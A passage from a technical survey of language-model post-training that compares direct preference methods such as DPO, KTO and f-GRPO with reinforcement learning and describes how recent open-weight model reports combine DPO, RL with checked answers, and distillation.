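Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, join the families from the other direction, by putting the implicit reward inside a reinforcement-learning loss. They treat direct methods as ways of estimating how far apart the distributions of preferred and rejected answers are. When the feedback is a score, f-GRPO samples a group of answers and uses the above-average ones as "preferred" and the below-average ones as "rejected". Its loss for one answer is

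−w g( r̂ ) if the score is above average, and w f*( g( r̂ ) ) if it is below.

Here w is a positive weight that depends on the answer's score and probability, and f* and g are functions that follow from the chosen distance measure. For the KL divergence, g(r̂) = r̂ and f*(g(r̂)) = exp(r̂ − 1), so the push on a bad answer weakens as its probability falls.

Haldar and colleagues prove that, for suitable choices of g, the average reward rises in every round until the policy gives only answers with the highest reward. The proof assumes unlimited samples and exact minimisation in each round. In the example, the policy converges to always answering B, which maximises the reward but not the KL-penalised objective.

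A second loss, f-HAL, gives weight λ to a direct loss on stored preference pairs and the remaining weight to f-GRPO. The stored pairs help constrain the policy when the reward comes from an imperfect model that the policy could exploit. Haldar and colleagues report that, in their own experiments, f-GRPO improved on GRPO in maths and f-HAL reduced such exploitation in safety training.

### Where a method stops being direct

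All these methods except GRPO and its close variants use log-ratios to the reference policy as DPO does, but they need different things during training. In the table, "new scores" means that the policy generates new answers during training and something has to score them.

| Method | How it deals with Z(x) | New scores | Who reported the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward distillation | Cancels it between two answers | No | Its developers |
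| REBEL | Cancels it between two answers | Yes | Its developers; one offline round by Matrenok and colleagues |
| DRO | Learns it | No | Its developers |
| Kimi k1.5 loss | Replaces it with the average reward | Yes | Its developers |
| A*-PO | Estimates it before training | Yes | Its developers |
| QRPO | Makes it a known constant | No | Its developers |
| KTO | Cancels it against a batch average | No | Its developers; less favourable tests by others |
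| PRO | Cancels it between pairs of answers | No | Its developers |
| f-GRPO | Leaves it out | Yes | Its developers |

REBEL, the Kimi loss and A*-PO use the optimal-policy formula but still need a separate reward to score new text during training. With fresh answers, their squared losses also produce the ordinary policy gradient on average, so it makes more sense to count them as explicit-reward training with a simpler update. f-GRPO belongs in that group for the same reasons, although its update is different.

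Reward distillation and QRPO train on stored answers with an ordinary regression loss, but something has to score those answers. If the scores come from a learned reward model, developers must again train two models, and the direct method is only the second stage. If the scores come from unit tests or an answer key, no reward model is necessary. KTO and PRO are the only methods here whose published tests include training on plain human labels for single answers, without a reward model or newly generated text. DRO could be used in the same way.

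Most developers with an automatic checker can also run it on new answers, so the relevant question for them is how an offline method such as QRPO compares with GRPO when both use the same checker and the same amount of computation. Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO only with other offline methods and list the comparison with GRPO as an open question.

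## What published training recipes use direct methods for

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often publish technical reports on how they trained their models. In 2023 and 2024, many of these developers used DPO to train on preferences. By 2026, several of the best-known developers used reinforcement learning for both preferences and reasoning, while others still used a direct method for part of training.

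### Llama 3

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* dates the spread of DPO to the release of the model Zephyr-β in October 2023. DPO had appeared that May, but developers took some months to find suitable data and to discover that DPO needs surprisingly low learning rates. Tülu 2, Nvidia's Nemotron 4 340B and Meta's Llama 3 later used DPO or a variant.

Llama 3 is the largest of these, with up to 405 billion parameters. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey, reports that Meta also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better. At two bytes per parameter, the largest Llama 3 model takes up 810 gigabytes. PPO can need four models of that size in memory (the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value function), while DPO needs only the policy once the reference probabilities have been computed. Xu and colleagues (2024) got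 better results from PPO, but only after carefully tuning models with at most 34 billion parameters. Repeating that tuning at 405 billion would be very expensive.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two changes Meta made to the DPO loss, one of which was to leave out formatting tokens, such as the markers that open and close an answer. With these tokens in the loss, models sometimes repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Meta hypothesises that this happens because the same tokens occur in both answers of a pair, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at once. These effects cancel for an opening marker that follows the same prompt in both answers, but not for the end marker, which follows different text in each, so the model may learn to stop in the wrong places.

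In theory, masking the end marker should do little harm. The reference policy usually gives the marker a probability near one when an answer is complete, so its log-ratio would normally be close to zero.

Meta also added the ordinary fine-tuning loss on preferred answers to the DPO loss, with a weight of 0.2. This term helped keep the format intact and stopped the preferred answers from losing probability. So even the best-known use of DPO didn't optimise the exact loss used in the proofs.

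### From Tülu 3 to Olmo 3

The research institute Ai2 combined DPO with reinforcement learning in *Tulu 3* (2024). Ai2 first fine-tuned the model on example answers, then trained it on preference pairs with DPO, and finally used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which it calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The preference pairs compare the fine-tuned model's answers with those of other models, so they are partly on-policy at the start of DPO.

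The Chinese company DeepSeek centred the training of DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and programming. It used GRPO, and because an automatic check can mark every new answer to these tasks, nobody has to collect preference pairs. Lambert expects the success of such reasoning models to bring investment back to reinforcement learning for preferences too, since developers will already have the infrastructure.

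Ai2 nevertheless kept DPO when it built its own reasoning models. The Think models in *Olmo 3* (2025), which write out long reasoning before they answer, go through fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR. Ai2 reports consistent gains from all three stages. Reinforcement learning also improved the model more after DPO than directly after fine-tuning.

Ai2 found that DPO improved the model's maths and programming, not just its style, when it contrasted preferred answers with a weak model's answers. Further fine-tuning on the preferred answers made the model worse, so the model must have learned something from the contrast that it did not learn from the preferred answers alone.

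DPO may help the next stage by reducing the number of groups in which every answer fails, since these give GRPO no signal. If a model solves a problem one time in a hundred, a group of 16 answers has a 15 per cent chance of containing a success. Raising the success rate to 5 per cent would increase that chance to 56 per cent. These figures are calculations rather than measurements from Olmo 3, and other explanations are possible.

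DPO also takes little compute at this scale. *GAW-PO* (2026) reuses about 209,000 pairs, or 80 per cent of the preference data for Olmo 3's Instruct model, and reports that a full training run of a seven-billion-parameter model takes about 40 GPU-hours. Those pairs contain at most 2,048 tokens, so pairs with long reasoning would need more compute.

### Online DPO in Ministral 3

Mistral uses online DPO as the last training stage for all the post-trained models in *Ministral 3* (2026), which have 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The instruct models go straight from fine-tuning to online DPO, while the reasoning models go through GRPO in between.

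In the online stage, the policy writes two answers to each prompt, and a separate reward model estimates the probability p that the first is better. Instead of labelling one answer as preferred, Mistral computes the loss both ways and weights the two results by p and 1 − p. This prevents the gap between the answers' implicit rewards from growing without limit, a problem Azar and colleagues warned of. If p is 0.8, the loss is lowest when the first answer's implicit reward is log 4, or about 1.39, above the second's, ignoring some rescaling.

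Sampling fresh answers also let Mistral deal with faults that stored pairs might not contain. Its models sometimes got stuck in a loop and never finished an answer, so Mistral automatically counted those answers as losers. The policy could also run tools while writing, which improved its tool use. Mistral reports that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than fine-tuning alone or offline DPO, but gives no figures.

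The reasoning models already receive an explicit reward for chat before online DPO. Their GRPO training starts with maths, programming and visual reasoning. A second phase covers chat, instruction following and open-ended reasoning. In this phase, a language model checks each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward is the share of criteria met. The models still lagged in conversation after both phases, so Mistral added online DPO and applied the reward model to the final answer but not the reasoning.

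This last stage substantially improved the two larger models on chat benchmarks. The smallest model showed no significant gain on public benchmarks but did better in Mistral's own human evaluations. These results support online DPO as a finishing stage, but Mistral doesn't report how it compares with a policy gradient that uses the same pairwise reward model.

### A DPO stage that Nvidia left out

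*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives the clearest numbers for what a direct stage adds, although the released model was trained without one. Nvidia tested DPO as a way to stop the model from calling tools that it didn't have. The model wrote 32 solutions to each of 1,000 maths problems and 1,000 multiple-choice science questions. The developers preferred correct solutions and, in one part of the data, rejected any solution that called an unavailable tool. This produced about 50,000 preference samples.

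Training took only 50 steps with a batch size of 128, or 6,400 samples in total. The loss included a fine-tuning term with a weight of 0.2, the same as in Llama 3, and a small extra KL penalty. The table gives the results without tools on AIME 2025, a maths competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Test | Accuracy before DPO | Accuracy after DPO | False tool calls before | False tool calls after |
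|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 80.88% | 84.58% | 1.25% | 0% |
| GPQA | 65.15% | 69.19% | 8.33% | 0.7% |

False tool calls on GPQA fell sharply. The gain in accuracy is less certain, because the most widely used version of GPQA has only 198 questions, and four points there would be about eight questions. Still, a very short DPO run on checked samples improved tool behaviour without hurting reasoning.

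Nvidia left DPO out of the final recipe because reinforcement learning had already achieved comparable performance. A developer who needs reinforcement learning for other tasks gains little from an extra DPO stage that fixes the same fault. But the same result is a good reason to use DPO if a developer doesn't have the infrastructure for reinforcement learning.

For chat, Nvidia used an explicit reward. It trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to compare two answers in writing and then score them, arguing that such generative reward models generalise better than Bradley–Terry ones and are harder to exploit. Each training step used 128 prompts with 16 answers each. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 judgements per prompt, so Nvidia compared each answer with only two others, which took 16. Each step still required generating 2,048 new answers and running the large model for 2,048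 judgements, whereas DPO on stored pairs requires neither.

The explicit reward also made it easy to correct a side effect. The model's reasoning grew longer during chat training, although the judge was given only the final answers. Nvidia added a bonus for answers that were short compared with others in the same group, and verbosity fell by 30 per cent with no loss of accuracy.

### Distillation between models

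Several 2026 recipes contain another stage that needs no separate reward model. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and learns to match a teacher model's token probabilities. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) merges more than ten specialist models in this way. DeepSeek first trains each specialist with fine-tuning and GRPO, then trains the final model to minimise a weighted sum of

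KL( π_θ ‖ π_teacher )

over the teachers, using text that the student has written.

Matching the teacher is the same as optimising its implicit reward with fresh samples. If the reward for an answer is this implicit reward, β log( π_teacher(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), the reference policy cancels and the KL-penalised objective equals −β KL( π_θ ‖ π_teacher ).

Distillation also provides feedback on every token. In its simplest form, the advantage of a token is log( π_teacher / π_θ ). If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is log 3, or about 1.10, so training raises that token's probability. In *GLM-5* (2026), the Chinese developer Zhipu uses this advantage in the final training stage to recover skills lost during earlier reinforcement learning. One answer per prompt is enough because the update no longer needs a group average. DeepSeek found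 the one-token estimate too noisy and instead compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary.

Distillation needs a teacher that already has the skill. DeepSeek trained its teachers with explicit rewards, so its distillation passes on the results of reinforcement learning rather than replacing it. Nvidia also combines the two methods. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) uses RLVR, reinforcement learning on software engineering and then RLHF, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) adds distillation from specialist teachers. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a teacher trained mainly by RLHF for chat accounts for 30 per cent of the distillation for the Super model.

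Distillation can also fill the stage between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, where Olmo 3 uses DPO. Meta, which had chosen DPO for Llama 3, distils a larger model into *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) at this stage, and found that doing so consistently improved the results of reinforcement learning. Ai2 found the same for DPO, so the benefit may come from a good intermediate stage rather than from preference pairs in particular. Neither developer reports a comparison of DPO and distillation.

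### How far the division of labour holds

Most of these recipes use explicit rewards for reasoning and tool use, but only some use direct methods for style, instruction following and a low-compute first pass.

DeepSeek-V4 uses rules and tests for easily checked tasks and a generative reward model for the rest. The policy itself serves as this reward model, judging answers against written criteria. In tests by Razin and colleagues, asking a model to judge an answer generalised much better than using its implicit reward.

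*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one expert for agentic tasks and another for alignment. Both go through a short fine-tuning phase and then reinforcement learning before distillation merges them. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes reinforcement-learning stages ordered by how easily the policy can exploit each reward, with maths and programming early and the learned preference reward last.

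| Report | Reasoning, programming and tools | Chat and preferences |
|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3*, Think models | DPO, then RLVR | The same stages |
| *Ministral 3*, reasoning models | GRPO with checked answers | GRPO with written criteria, then online DPO |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | GRPO with checked answers | RLHF with a generative reward model |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | GRPO with rules and tests | GRPO with a generative reward model |
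| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |
| *Rufus-Air* | Reinforcement learning | RLHF, as the last stage |

Training for instruction following has partly moved to explicit rewards because software can check many instructions, such as word limits. Nvidia built 46,000 tasks with automatically checked constraints for Nemotron 3 Nano, and another 3,000 in which a language model judges whether responses follow subtler instructions.

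Some recipes still use plain preference training after fine-tuning. *EngGPT2* (2026) uses APO, a DPO-style method with no separate reward model. Its developers saved 16 checkpoints, one every 100 steps, and explored ways of averaging their weights with those of the fine-tuned model. This is a way to look for a good amount of preference training with little compute.

### Why recipes are weak evidence about methods

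A recipe records what a developer chose, and that choice depends on budget, existing software and past experience as well as quality. *Rufus-Air* describes its order of stages as "one that worked, not one shown to be optimal", and says that earlier experiments and the compute budget shaped it. The developers didn't track the same set of benchmarks through every stage, so they don't attribute changes in scores between stages to any one stage.

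Even a careful before-and-after test shows only that a stage helped at that point in that recipe. Ai2's gains from DPO don't show what extra reinforcement learning would have achieved with the same compute. Nvidia's statement that reinforcement learning did comparably well comes closer to that comparison, but its published DPO table has no column for reinforcement learning.

The contribution of preference training is harder to trace when a model learns from a teacher model. Mistral compared versions of a teacher with and without preference training. Fine-tuning a student from the preference-trained version always gave substantially better results, and the advantage remained after the student's own preference training. A model with no DPO stage can therefore still benefit from DPO if its teacher was trained with it.

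The sample of developers is also skewed. Ai2 started its Tülu 3 project partly because advances in post-training often come without open data or recipes. The leading closed laboratories disclose little about their training algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether they use direct methods, or for what.
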